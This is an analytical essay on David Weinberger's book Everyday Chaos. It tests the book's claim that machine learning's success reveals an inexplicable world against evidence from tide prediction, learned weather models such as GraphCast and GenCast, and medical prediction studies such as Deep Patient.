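# David Weinberger's Everyday Chaos: machine learning, prediction and the limits of explanation

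## The book, its argument and its reviews

David Weinberger's *Everyday Chaos*, published by Harvard Business Review Press in May 2019, is about machine learning and what its success implies about the world. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing the rules of its behaviour. These programs often predict better than older scientific or commercial models, and often nobody can follow how. Weinberger concludes from this that the world is more particular and more tangled than our explanations suggest, and that we should stop expecting an explanation every time.

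Weinberger earned a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Toronto in 1979, taught the subject for some years, and then went into marketing for software companies. Since 2004 he has held various posts at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Between 2018 and 2024 he also worked on and off as a writer in groups at Google concerned with the social and moral effects of AI.

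Many of the book's ideas had already appeared in April 2017, in Weinberger's Wired essay *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (2017), which he called *Alien knowledge* (2017) on his blog. The essay was not quite the book's origin, since Weinberger (2019) mentions in *Data and our future* that he spent six years on the writing. But much of the essay, including examples, reappears in the book's second chapter. Part of that chapter is online as an uncorrected page proof dated December 2018, and wording quoted from the proof may differ from the printed text.

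### How a machine learning model is made

*Our world is a black box*, Weinberger's 2021 essay for Aeon, uses the example of a program that reads handwritten numbers. A traditional programmer would tell the computer that a 1 is an upright line and an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one. Real handwriting breaks these rules all the time, so the program makes a lot of mistakes.

With machine learning, developers supply thousands of images of handwritten numerals, each labeled with the right answer, without describing what any numeral looks like. The training program looks for statistical relationships among the pixels of images that share a label. For example, dark pixels in a roughly vertical line make a 1 more likely and a 3 less likely. The resulting model takes a new image and returns a probability for each of the ten possible answers.

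Deep learning, the kind Weinberger mostly has in mind, does this with neural networks of many layers. Training adjusts numbers in the network called weights. Ten numerals are a small problem, but when the inputs are hundreds of facts about each of several hundred thousand patients, the network of weights can become so intricate that people cannot trace how the model gets from input to output, which makes it opaque, or a black box.

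### The argument in steps

Weinberger thinks most of us carry around four assumptions about how things happen, which Bob Morris's review of *Everyday Chaos* lists from its eleventh page. Events follow laws. We can understand what happens and why. We can make things happen by pulling the right lever. Effects are in proportion to their causes. The case against them runs roughly like this:

1. To predict anything, people used to cut the world down to a few factors and the rules connecting them, because a few were all they could handle.
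2. A machine learning model can take in far more factors, and keep track of how they interact, whether or not a person could follow it.
3. Models of this kind often predict better than the simplified ones.
4. So the world is more complex than our rules suggest, and its particulars (the individual facts of each case) count for more.
5. So we should change how we predict, plan and explain.

The last step requires us to stop insisting on always understanding how things happen, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), a notice for an extract from the book. We would then be accepting what Weinberger calls inexplicability, which means that some outcomes have too many interacting causes for anyone to explain.

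Weinberger uses the "chaos" of his title loosely. In mathematics, chaos means that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. He sometimes means this and sometimes means only that a great many things affect one another, though a system can have either property without the other.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about history and tools, and cases can settle them. Step 4 is a claim about reality, and most of what is distinctive in the book depends on it.

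### Conceptual models and working models

In *Everyday Chaos*, Weinberger distinguishes between conceptual models and working models, which people tend to confuse. A conceptual model is our idea of how something works, including its parts and the rules that connect them. A working model is the device, calculation or program that produces the predictions. The working model often isn't just the conceptual model put into practice, although it is natural to assume that it is.

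A spreadsheet fits the assumption well enough. People at a company think of it as sales, costs and headcount joined by formulas, and the spreadsheet contains exactly those. The armillary that Antonio Santucci finished in 1593 does not fit, because it made good predictions from a badly wrong idea. It was a huge nest of geared rings that showed where the planets would stand in the sky on any night. Santucci put the Earth at the centre and held to the ancient belief that heavenly bodies move only in perfect circles. The planets do not appear to move that way, so he mounted turning gears on other turning gears until the paths came out right.

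Sometimes there is hardly any conceptual model. In 1943 the US Army Corps of Engineers put prisoners of war to work building a 200-acre scale model of the Mississippi basin, and by 1949 engineers could run water through it to see which towns would flood. Weinberger compares it with the MONIAC, a refrigerator-sized machine that the economist Alban William Housego Phillips built in 1949. Coloured water ran through its pipes and tanks to represent money moving between households, businesses and government. Phillips had built a theory into the machine, and the room for valves limited how many variables it could include. The river model was much more accurate, and it needed no theory of rivers because real water was running past real, if small, obstacles.

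The comparison is a little unfair to Phillips, since nobody has shown that an economy is as predictable as a river. The engineers also had to make assumptions. Weinberger's 2017 essay reports that they built the model at 1/2000 scale horizontally but 1/100 vertically, so that the Rockies stood 50 feet high, and trusted that this would not spoil the results. They also left the moon out of the model. Still, the example supports Weinberger's conclusion that we had working models without a conceptual model behind them before machine learning.

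Weinberger describes four changes. One is that the machine makes the model. People choose the data, set the goal and can adjust the results, but they don't have to say which features matter. Google researchers gave a system photographs containing dumbbells, without describing a dumbbell, and it produced an image of two discs joined by a bar. The image also included a muscular arm, because someone was usually holding the dumbbell in the photographs.

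The model also does not start from principles, as a calculation of a comet's path starts from Newton's laws. A usable rule may emerge from it, but there is no guarantee. Weinberger thinks one did emerge from AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which played less aggressively once its estimated chance of winning reached 70 per cent.

The model also doesn't have to simplify things to a scale that people can manage. Weinberger illustrates this with an imaginary medical system called Deep Asclepius, which examines over a thousand pieces of data about each person. In his example, your doctor tells you to eat less potassium because you fit the profile of people for whom too much of it raises the risk of Parkinson's disease. You ask what the profile is, but neither she nor anyone else knows.

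Finally, developers can change the model whenever they retrain it, and some systems update continuously. Scientific frameworks change slowly, at least on the historian Thomas Kuhn's account, in which data that don't fit the old framework accumulate for years before a new one replaces it. Navigation software can learn from traffic data that Route 128 gets congested around four in the afternoon, send drivers elsewhere, and so change the traffic data it will be fitted to next.

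Three of these differences concern how people make and maintain models. Only the freedom from simplification bears directly on what the world is like.

### From "it works" to "the world is like that"

Weinberger writes in the page proof that the success of deep learning "suggests to us that the world does not separate ..." governed by a handful of laws. He had made a stronger claim in the 2017 essay, that the world is more like the way our computers and sensors represent it than the way the human mind perceives it. "Chaos is truth" is the motto on his profile at metaLAB, a Harvard research group.

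Weinberger's own example of the armillary is the best reason to doubt this step. Santucci's machine predicted well, but its mechanism was nothing like the solar system. It was intricate because Santucci used only circles, and Kepler later produced a simpler model with ellipses. So a successful model's complexity can come entirely from the method. The same may be true of a neural network. It has many weights because its designers gave it that many, and it would have just as many if they trained it on something simple.

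The complication can also come from the data, as it did harmlessly with the arm on the dumbbell and more dangerously in an example from the 2017 essay. A neural network estimated which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. It was generally more accurate than models built by hand from known rules, but it put patients with asthma in the low-risk group. They did survive well, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The pattern was real, but it reflected how hospitals treated these patients, and sending them home because of it could have killed them. "It takes a human eye to spot this sort of error," Weinberger comments, though more exactly it took people who already had a conceptual model of asthma.

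The inference also needs a comparison, because a complex model is evidence of a complex world only if it clearly beats the best simple model on the same information. Weinberger reports that Andrew Jennings of the credit-scoring company FICO told him the company had tested machine learning against its hand-made models and found no significant difference. One negative case proves little, but it does show that step 3 needs the word "often". It also suggests a selection problem, since successes become famous examples while neural networks that only match a formula are rarely written about.

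Learned models leave things out too. Deep Patient, the hospital program Weinberger describes at the start of the book, used about five hundred factors per patient, which is many more than a doctor uses but far from everything. Weinberger is also inconsistent about how much people contribute to such models. In the Aeon essay, he says developers train a machine on Go without telling it the rules. In the 2017 essay, he says AlphaGo starts with the legal moves, and in the page proof he says a later version starts with only the rules.

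A more basic objection is that machine learning must itself generalise to be useful. A model that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones, a fault that engineers call overfitting. It is hard to see how a technique that depends on generalising could reveal a world where generalisations fall short.

Weinberger anticipates this objection in the Aeon essay and answers it by distinguishing two kinds of generalisation. The traditional kind is a stated rule that we can understand, apply to new cases ourselves and often use to deduce other things. The kind inside a machine learning model may be unintelligible, it yields probabilities, and in practice people can apply it only by running the model. It can also be oddly specific. A pattern of veins in a retinal scan might point to arthritis, but only when fifty other factors in the health record have certain values, and those fifty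 can themselves vary depending on how they relate to one another.

This describes the difference well and refutes the charge that he has forgotten overfitting, but it doesn't justify the inference. A model that succeeds on patients outside its training data has captured regularities that hold from one patient to the next, even if people cannot read them. The success of such models shows that some of the world's order is too intricate for us to understand, not that the order is an illusion.

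When he is more careful, Weinberger makes only a weaker claim. In the Aeon essay he grants that laws exist but says they are not sufficient for understanding what happens. If you drop a coin, you can calculate roughly how long it will take to fall from gravity, air resistance, the coin's mass and the height. For complete accuracy you would also need to account for the pigeons stirring up the air and the pull of a distant comet. This is true, but it follows from Newton's law of gravitation, and Weinberger says in the page proof that Newton knew it well, so it was understood long before machine learning.

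Besides, the comet makes no difference worth measuring. Weinberger concedes something similar in the 2017 essay, where he lists the influences on a billiard ball, from the fibres of the felt to the pull of the moon, and admits that perhaps none of them decides whether the ball goes in. Everything can affect everything even if nearly all of the effects are negligible. Whether the neglected details add up to enough to spoil a simple rule has to be judged separately for each domain, and the answer will be different for patients than for coins.

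### The later chapters

Chapters 3 to 7 are about how to act in such a world. They begin with unanticipation, Weinberger's word for acting without first predicting what will happen. In an A/B test, for example, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and keeps the one that does better, with no theory of why. Or it releases a minimum viable product, a bare first version, and watches what customers do with it. Open platforms and video games that players can modify leave even more to other people. Passages that readers have copied onto the book's Goodreads page give the gist of the rest. Chapter 4 plays down single causes in favour of interoperability, the degree to which parts of different systems can work together. Weinberger suggests that strategy should open as many paths as possible instead of picking one, and that progress comes more from lowering the barriers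 to invention than from aiming at a destination. The last chapter is about morality and meaning. Most of the practical advice would still hold if step 4 were wrong, since an A/B test is worth running whenever trying something is easier than working it out, however orderly the world may be.

### What reviewers made of it

No scholarly journal or major newspaper seems to have reviewed *Everyday Chaos*. The existing reviews are mostly short and warm. Simon Cocking, writing for Irish Tech News, calls it one of the best books the site had received lately and praises Weinberger's clear explanations. He picks out an early example, the Game of Life, a computer program in which four rules produce complex and unexpected results. Cocking raises no objections, though the example also shows that a world can be very hard to predict and still run on simple rules.

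Morris calls the book "a brilliant achievement" and says it made him see that many of his own ideas rested on obsolete or wrong assumptions. He reports the argument carefully but does not test it. A favourable column in KMWorld's *Data and our future* praises the stories and the "mental maps"; Weinberger himself writes for the magazine. The podcaster Michael Garfield does discuss the idea of an unknowable world, and admires Weinberger's calm about it.

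The doubts come from ordinary readers, though 127 of the 202 ratings on Goodreads are four or five stars. In the longest favourable review there, posted three months before publication, David Wineberg accepts the whole argument and extends it, writing that machines need no hypotheses and that demanding explanations from them only shows our insecurity. Weinberger doesn't go that far, and wants human oversight of such systems.

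Maurizio Codogno, writing in Italian, is the sharpest of the critics on Goodreads. He finds the book too optimistic. He points out that the winner of an A/B test may have won because of a statistical fluctuation, and that a book that shows only winning examples suffers from survivorship bias. He also doesn't see why a highly connected world should make progress come in leaps, when more people working on a problem ought to mean more small improvements. He still recommends the book as a record of how our perception of the world is changing. His objections are good and apply mainly to the later chapters.

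Two other readers question the claim about the world itself. Joe Born is interested in the idea that machine learning might be inexplicable because the world is, but is "not sure it's true". A reviewer who signs as Nestor counters with the scientist Stephen Wolfram's view that simple rules underlie complex systems, and adds that how AI works is not yet fully understood but won't always be a mystery. Neither spends more than a few sentences on the point. Several more readers complain that the second half is slow or repetitive.

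Universities seem to have used the ideas mostly in teaching. The casebook for a spring 2019 course, H2O's *Internet & Society* (2019), assigns the 2017 essay with a question for students about when an uninterpretable algorithm with good results might be acceptable. Others share Weinberger's starting point. The Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre, summarises an essay by its president, David Krakauer, about a split between understanding and prediction that has opened in recent years. That split is much easier to establish than the conclusion Weinberger draws from it.

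### Restatements since 2019

Weinberger has kept reworking the thesis. When the Aeon essay came out, he wrote in a blog post, *Dust Rising* (2021), that he found the ideas hard and had little sense of whether he had got them right.

By 2024 Weinberger had made his claim about generalisation more precise and extended his whole argument to ethics. He now called it simply wrong to say that machine learning does not generalise. He proposed that the model is itself the generalisation, though an odd one, because it keeps the particulars instead of absorbing them into a rule. He saw a similarity to the ethics of care, a feminist school of moral philosophy that dates back to Carol Gilligan's 1982 book *In a Different Voice*. Its followers consider the people and relationships in a situation before any principle.

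Weinberger illustrates this with a restaurant bill. Five old friends could split it equally, which seems fair until you learn that one of them is short of money. Another is a billionaire, who might quietly pay, though that could hurt the poorer friend's pride. Then it turns out that the poorer friend ordered the truffles. No framework settles the matter, and whatever the friends decide will be little help to a different five next week. Weinberger thinks that living with machine learning might make people readier to reason this way, but he grants that a technology and a philosophy can resemble each other without either influencing the other.

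Weinberger returns to this hope in *AIs can help humans really see the world, teach us about ourselves* (2025) and in a new book devoted to it, *Beautiful Particulars*. MIT Press scheduled the 184-page book for release on 3 November 2026. Its subtitle is *How AI's Attention to the Smallest of Differences Is Reshaping Our Biggest Ideas*, according to Harvard Square's notice for a bookshop talk, *David Weinberger at Harvard Book Store*. According to the publisher's description, Weinberger asks how the idea of AI may already be changing the way we think about ourselves and the world. The claim that it is changing our thinking is about people's beliefs, and it could be true even if step 4 is false. No reviews of the book seem to have appeared yet.

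## Tides and weather: predicting with and without physical laws

Tides, rivers and weather are a good test of Weinberger's argument because physicists have long known the laws behind all three. It is not yet clear how well we can predict them without using those laws.

### Kelvin's tide machine

Newton explained the tides by the gravity of the moon and sun, but his formulas gave only rough answers for a real harbour. Coastlines, sea passages and uneven depths distort the tide differently in every place. In Weinberger's account, Lord Kelvin found a way around this in 1867. He treated the tide at any one place as the sum of many simple tides, each with its own steady rhythm:

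height = Σ Aᵢ cos(wᵢt + pᵢ)

Here t is time, and height is measured from mean sea level. Each simple tide has a size Aᵢ, a speed wᵢ (a full turn divided by its period) and a timing pᵢ. Kelvin worked out the formulas with the help of George Darwin, Charles Darwin's son (misidentified in the page proof as his brother). He then designed a machine that added up the terms with chains and pulleys and drew the curve. By 1914 a successor had fifteen thousand parts.

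Two simple tides are enough to show how it works. The sun's main tide has a period of 12.00 hours. The moon's has a period of 12.42 hours, because the moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns, so a harbour takes about 50 minutes more than a day to come back under it. Suppose that at one harbour the moon's tide rises 2 metres above the mean and the sun's 0.7 metres. When they peak together, high water is at 2.7 metres, which is a spring tide. The moon's tide then falls another 0.42 hours behind on every cycle. After 12 × 12.42 / 0.42 hours, or about 14.8 days, it is a whole cycle behind and the two peak together again. Halfway through that period, the moon's high tide meets the sun's low tide, and high water reaches only 1.3 metres, which is a neap tide.

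The moon's distance from the Earth and its position north or south of the equator also vary, which adds simple tides with other periods. One can picture each of these tides as the effect of an extra, imaginary sun or moon. Weinberger emphasizes these imaginary bodies. In the page proof, he calls the machine "knowingly, even wildly, divorced from its conceptual model", and he jokes that Kelvin would have added sea serpents if they had helped.

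A formula with enough cosines, whatever their speeds, can reproduce any past record of the tide and still fail to predict next year's. Kelvin's formula works because its speeds come from astronomy and are the same at every port on Earth. Only the sizes and timings of the cosines come from local measurements. The imaginary moons are a way to keep track of the motions of the real moon and sun. The fitted numbers partly support Weinberger, since they account for a harbour's peculiarities without anyone understanding them, but they can do so only once the speeds are known.

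### A river without a theory

The US Army Corps of Engineers built a scale model of the Mississippi basin, which drains 41 per cent of the United States, and could make predictions with it without needing a formula for the river. Weinberger reports that the model is credited with preventing $65 million of damage in Omaha in 1952, and that some people consider it more accurate than the digital models.

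The water in the Mississippi model obeyed the laws of fluid motion whether or not anyone stated them, but the engineers still needed some theory to choose the scale. At 1/2000 in every direction, a river ten metres deep would be five millimetres deep in the model, and friction and surface tension would matter far more than in the real river. The engineers used a vertical scale of 1/100, which made the same depth ten centimetres. Weinberger mentions a similar distortion in a model of San Francisco Bay, and he doubts that the Mississippi model would have been reliable about climate change or algae.

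A neural network has no such help, since it isn't made of weather. Any physics in it has to come from its training.

### Weather from equations

At the start of the twentieth century, the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of physics. He needed seven variables: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind in three directions. If you know their values everywhere now, you can use the equations to calculate their values a moment later, and repeat the calculation until you have a forecast for tomorrow.

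The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather from physical laws by hand and published the result in 1922. Weinberger says that the calculation took six weeks and gave an air pressure 150 times too high. This can't be right, since that is the pressure about a kilometre and a half under the sea. Histories of meteorology report instead that Richardson calculated a rise of 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal air pressure, when the real pressure hardly changed. The error came from his starting data rather than from the physical laws. The winds and pressures he used were out of balance with each other, so the equations produced huge, fast waves that the real atmosphere did not contain. Much later, the meteorologist Peter Lynch smoothed out the imbalance, repeated the calculation and got a reasonable answer.

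Chaos is a separate obstacle that would remain even if the equations were perfect. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), explain that errors as large as those in today's starting data double about once a day. If all errors grew at that rate, halving the starting error would always add another day to the forecast, and good enough instruments would let us forecast months ahead. But in physics-based simulations, tiny errors grow much faster. They scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, spread outwards from the storms, and reach even the largest weather systems after about two weeks. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less. Selz and Craig reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this faster growth, which limits forecasts to about two weeks however small the starting error.

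Weather can be unpredictable because of its laws, so failed forecasts are not evidence that the laws are missing or too crude. In *The future of predictability*, Weinberger (2017) distinguishes the two ideas more clearly than the book does, listing the discovery that simple rules can quickly produce complex results separately from the arrival of machines that can handle more data than we can.

### How a learned forecast works

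When the book came out in 2019, the best weather forecasts still came from physical equations. Pangu-Weather, published in 2023, was the first machine learning model to outperform the leading physics-based one, by a small margin. Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed the same year.

GraphCast's developers trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that supplies about forty years of examples. Each example begins with two states of the atmosphere six hours apart. A state is a list of temperatures, winds, humidities and other values at points all over the globe and at many heights. The network uses these two states to calculate the state six hours after the second. The training program compares the result with the ERA5 state for that time and adjusts the network's 37 million weights to reduce the squared error. Training also includes sequences of these six-hour predictions, reaching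 up to three days ahead.

To make a forecast, you give the trained network the two latest states, then feed its output back in as input. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast. The procedure uses no equations of motion. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) note in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that, once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

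Training a model to minimise squared error can blur its forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, a weak storm spread across both tracks. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, avoids this by starting from random noise and refining it, step by step, into one possible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead. Different noise produces a different forecast, so fifty runs make an ensemble. If it rains in fifteen of them, the forecast chance of rain is 30 per cent.

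### Scores, services and records

The usual standard of comparison is the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs it as a single detailed forecast, called HRES, and as an ensemble of fifty. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared three-day forecasts of temperatures near the ground, over land, in 2022. A forecast based on GenCast scored 17 per cent better than the IFS ensemble, and DeepMind's newer WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better. A standard statistical correction improved the IFS by 14 per cent, but both learned models still scored better without being corrected.

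ECMWF has run its own learned system, the AIFS, alongside the IFS since 2025. ECMWF's *Confirmation* announced new versions of both for 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF, the new AIFS beats the new IFS on snow cover and on waves several days ahead. Germany's weather service also has an operational learned global model, which *AICON* (2026) describes.

Average scores could hide a failure on extreme weather, where forecasts matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported such a failure in April 2026, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring grid points counted separately. GraphCast and Fuxi, another learned model, beat HRES at most lead times on ordinary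 days, but HRES beat both of them and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time on the records. The more an event exceeded the old record, the more the learned models underestimated how extreme it was. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with going beyond their training data.

The result suggests an argument against Weinberger, that the physical equations still apply when weather breaks a historical record, but two features of the study complicate it. First, all the learned models in the study gave single forecasts, and a model trained to predict an average will underestimate extremes even if it is otherwise accurate. Second, selecting only the cases in which a record was broken favours any model that forecasts records too often, because its false alarms aren't counted. Zhang and colleagues knew about this second problem, and HRES still did better when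 they selected cases by the forecast instead.

The later paper *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose second author led the April study, shows how much the results depend on scoring. It compared three learned models with HRES by scoring the same forecasts in several ways. HRES tended to win when only observed records counted, and the learned models generally won when false alarms counted as well. The learned models missed too many records, while HRES predicted too many. None of the scores is neutral. For example, one that favoured the learned models can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss.

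Ensembles allow a fairer test because each system gives a probability. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 per cent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than all fifty IFS forecasts. The figure was 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for the GenCast-based model. The statistical correction lowered the IFS figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the corrected IFS predicted records too often, and both learned models still had better overall scores for records. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles on the same year and found them ahead on heat and cold at almost every lead time, even far beyond the old records. The ensembles' lead on wind shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. The researchers also found that changing only the data used as the truth could reverse the ranking of single forecasts.

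On this evidence, the soft ceiling comes mainly from relying on single forecasts and from the way people scored them. Both ensemble studies cover only 2022, but they make it hard to argue that learned models just repeat past weather from their training data.

### Data that the laws helped to make

ERA5 is a reanalysis, a complete and physically plausible history of the weather. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, especially over oceans and high in the atmosphere. ECMWF fills them by running a physics-based model with a grid of about 31 kilometres and repeatedly correcting it with observations. GraphCast's developers did not write the laws of motion into their model, but they trained it on ERA5 data that those laws had helped to produce.

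The dependence continues every day, because the same ECMWF analysis supplies the starting conditions for both the IFS and the AIFS. When ECMWF changes the IFS, it also has to upgrade the AIFS. It fine-tuned the new AIFS ensemble on data from the new IFS. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that this training helped, but some scores still fell, most of all in the Arctic. The drop was smaller when the forecasts were compared with observations.

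Weinberger could reply that physics only fills gaps in the observations and that enough instruments would make it unnecessary, and he may turn out to be right. Developers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations. If those models do as well without a reanalysis at any stage, the objection to his view will be much weaker. So far, weather forecasting shows that models can predict very well without being given physical laws when people have used those laws to prepare the data.

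### What the models have picked up

A model can forecast well and still have the mechanism wrong, as Santucci's armillary did. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) looked for the mechanism in Pangu-Weather by adding a local disturbance to an averaged atmosphere, smoother than any real day in the training data. They expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it.

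That didn't happen in any of the four experiments. Steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. A disturbance over the western Pacific grew into storms with realistic fronts. In the third experiment, Hakim and Masanam imposed an area of low pressure without the winds that normally go with it, an imbalance like the one that ruined Richardson's forecast. Air first flowed towards the low, then turned, and after six hours blew around it, as the Earth's rotation requires. In the fourth experiment, weak lows over the subtropical Atlantic faded, while lows deeper than about 5 hectopascals became hurricanes unless the researchers removed the moisture from the air. Hakim and Masanam judged the results by their general pattern and did not run the same tests on a physics-based model. Still, surface resemblance to past weather maps can't easily explain the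 results.

So a network may contain something like laws that nobody wrote into it. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) suggest that these models solve physical equations that differ from the usual ones. They found that models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways. Their proposed equations are still a hypothesis, but if the equations are even roughly right, the success of these models is poor evidence that the world has no simple rules.

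Selz and Craig tested six learned weather models and found that none properly reproduced the butterfly effect. They gave each model starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model from Microsoft, showed no such burst. If they were right, weather would be predictable indefinitely, given good enough measurements. GraphCast showed a fast burst and GenCast a weak one, but both came from numerical noise spread over the globe instead of from storms. In the other two models, the burst disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different kind of processor. All the tests started from one date in June 2021. Selz and Craig see no sign that the fault harms daily forecasts, where the starting errors are far larger.

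Chen and colleagues found a related fault in newer ensemble models, including the AIFS. The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of wind energy at most scales, but the energy did not move from small scales to large ones as expected.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, but it worked for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards. They attribute this to coarse training data. The ERA5 dataset leaves out the small, fast motions through which errors spread, so a network trained on it learns a smoother atmosphere that is easier to predict in either direction.

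They tested this on Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one with 1-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, though its errors grew in a way closer to what the butterfly effect requires. The comparison is imperfect because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its mistakes can accumulate. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step behaved most like this simplified atmosphere, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on the slow variables alone at longer steps.

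Weinberger argues that machine learning succeeds because it no longer has to simplify the world. In weather forecasting, however, the learned models simplify more than the physics-based ones. GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps on a quarter-degree grid. Among the physics-based models, HRES uses a tenth-degree grid, and Germany's ICON takes steps of seconds or minutes. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the learned models forecast so well in large part because they leave out the particulars.

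## Deep Patient and AlphaGo: can people understand what the machine found?

Researchers could check the weather networks against known physical laws. Nobody has equations that predict who will develop schizophrenia, so medicine is a more likely place to find a model whose predictions people can't explain, and Weinberger's main example comes from there.

### How Deep Patient works

*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016) used electronic records from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. It represented each patient's history as 41,072 entries, most of them zero, covering diagnoses, drugs, procedures, laboratory tests and the topics of doctors' notes.

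They then trained a neural network to compress the records of 704,587 patients. They blanked out some of each patient's entries at random, and the network had to compress the rest into 500 numbers and rebuild the full record from them. Training adjusted the weights to make the rebuilt record match the original as closely as possible. A network can only fill in the blanks if it has learned which entries tend to occur together, such as insulin and diabetes. Miotto and colleagues stacked three such layers, and the last one produced the 500 numbers that represent a patient.

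These are the five hundred "factors" in Weinberger's account. Deep Patient produced them from a much longer list, though he describes them as what it looked at.

The researchers predicted diseases in a separate step, using 200,000 other patients to train one program for each of 78 diseases. Each program was a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees whose combined votes give a probability. They tested the forests on another 76,214 patients, using records up to the end of 2013 to predict new diagnoses in 2014.

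Their main measure was the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who will get the disease than to one who won't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, while the same kind of forest working from the uncompressed records averaged 0.659. Deep Patient reached 0.907 for diabetes with complications and 0.853 for schizophrenia, but stayed below 0.6 for high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes.

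### Would we see the pattern if someone showed us?

Weinberger argues in the page proof that we might not be able to understand what Deep Patient found. One factor may raise the risk of schizophrenia only in combination with others, and which others matter may vary from patient to patient. He compares this to a spouse starting to dress more formally, which means nothing alone but with other signs could point to new confidence, a hoped-for promotion or an affair. Five hundred numbers can form more than 20 million groups of three, and each number is already a blend of thousands of entries. Reading a printout of all the weights and trees would not help you understand what the machine found.

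This is a fair description of the program, but nobody had checked whether it is also true of what the program found. Miotto and colleagues did not examine which patterns lay behind the schizophrenia predictions, and they left it to future work to find out what rules the network had discovered and whether any were new.

Some of the patterns may have been ordinary. The forest scored 0.791 on schizophrenia without any deep learning, so the raw records already contained much of the signal. Deep Patient's data also included how many times a patient had taken each laboratory test, but not the results. Doctors usually order an uncommon test because something seems wrong, so the network may have been picking up their suspicions. Its failures on diabetes and high blood pressure fit this guess. Miotto and colleagues point out that doctors screen for both at routine checkups, so having taken the test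 is weak evidence of disease.

Weinberger adds that schizophrenia is extremely hard for doctors to predict, but the study did not compare Deep Patient with doctors or with a model that people can understand. Every score came from a random forest, and the methods it compared differed only in how they prepared the records. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much accuracy we would lose by insisting on a model we understand.

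### What the simple formulas could do

The book's second medical example does allow that comparison. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) used records from hospitals in San Francisco and Chicago. Weinberger gives the number of adults as 216,221, but that is the number of hospital stays, by 114,003 patients. The researchers arranged nearly everything in each record chronologically, 46.9 billion pieces of data in all, and averaged the predictions of three neural networks.

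For comparison, they used logistic regression, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. You can see how much each factor contributed. They based the regressions on scores from earlier medical studies, and the one for deaths had 28 factors. The table gives the AUC for San Francisco first and Chicago second.

| Outcome | Deep learning | Short regression |
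|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, predicted 24 hours after admission | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, predicted at discharge | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Stay of at least 7 days, predicted 24 hours after admission | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.74 |

If the alarm were set to catch 80 per cent of deaths, staff in San Francisco would have to check 7.4 patients for each one who went on to die, compared with 14.3 using the regression.

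But the neural networks had the whole record, while the other method had only a few dozen factors. In their supplement, the researchers also tried a logistic regression with far more of the record, and it came within about 0.02 of the neural networks for all three outcomes at both hospitals. Most of the advantage in the table therefore came from the additional data, and a formula that only adds things up could achieve most of that advantage.

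The result supports Weinberger's view that the particulars of a case matter, since thousands of them predicted better than 28 did. It gives much less support to the idea that they matter through interactions too complex to follow, because a regression of this kind mostly ignores interactions. A formula with thousands of weights is not easy to understand either, but you can still see what each entry added to a patient's risk.

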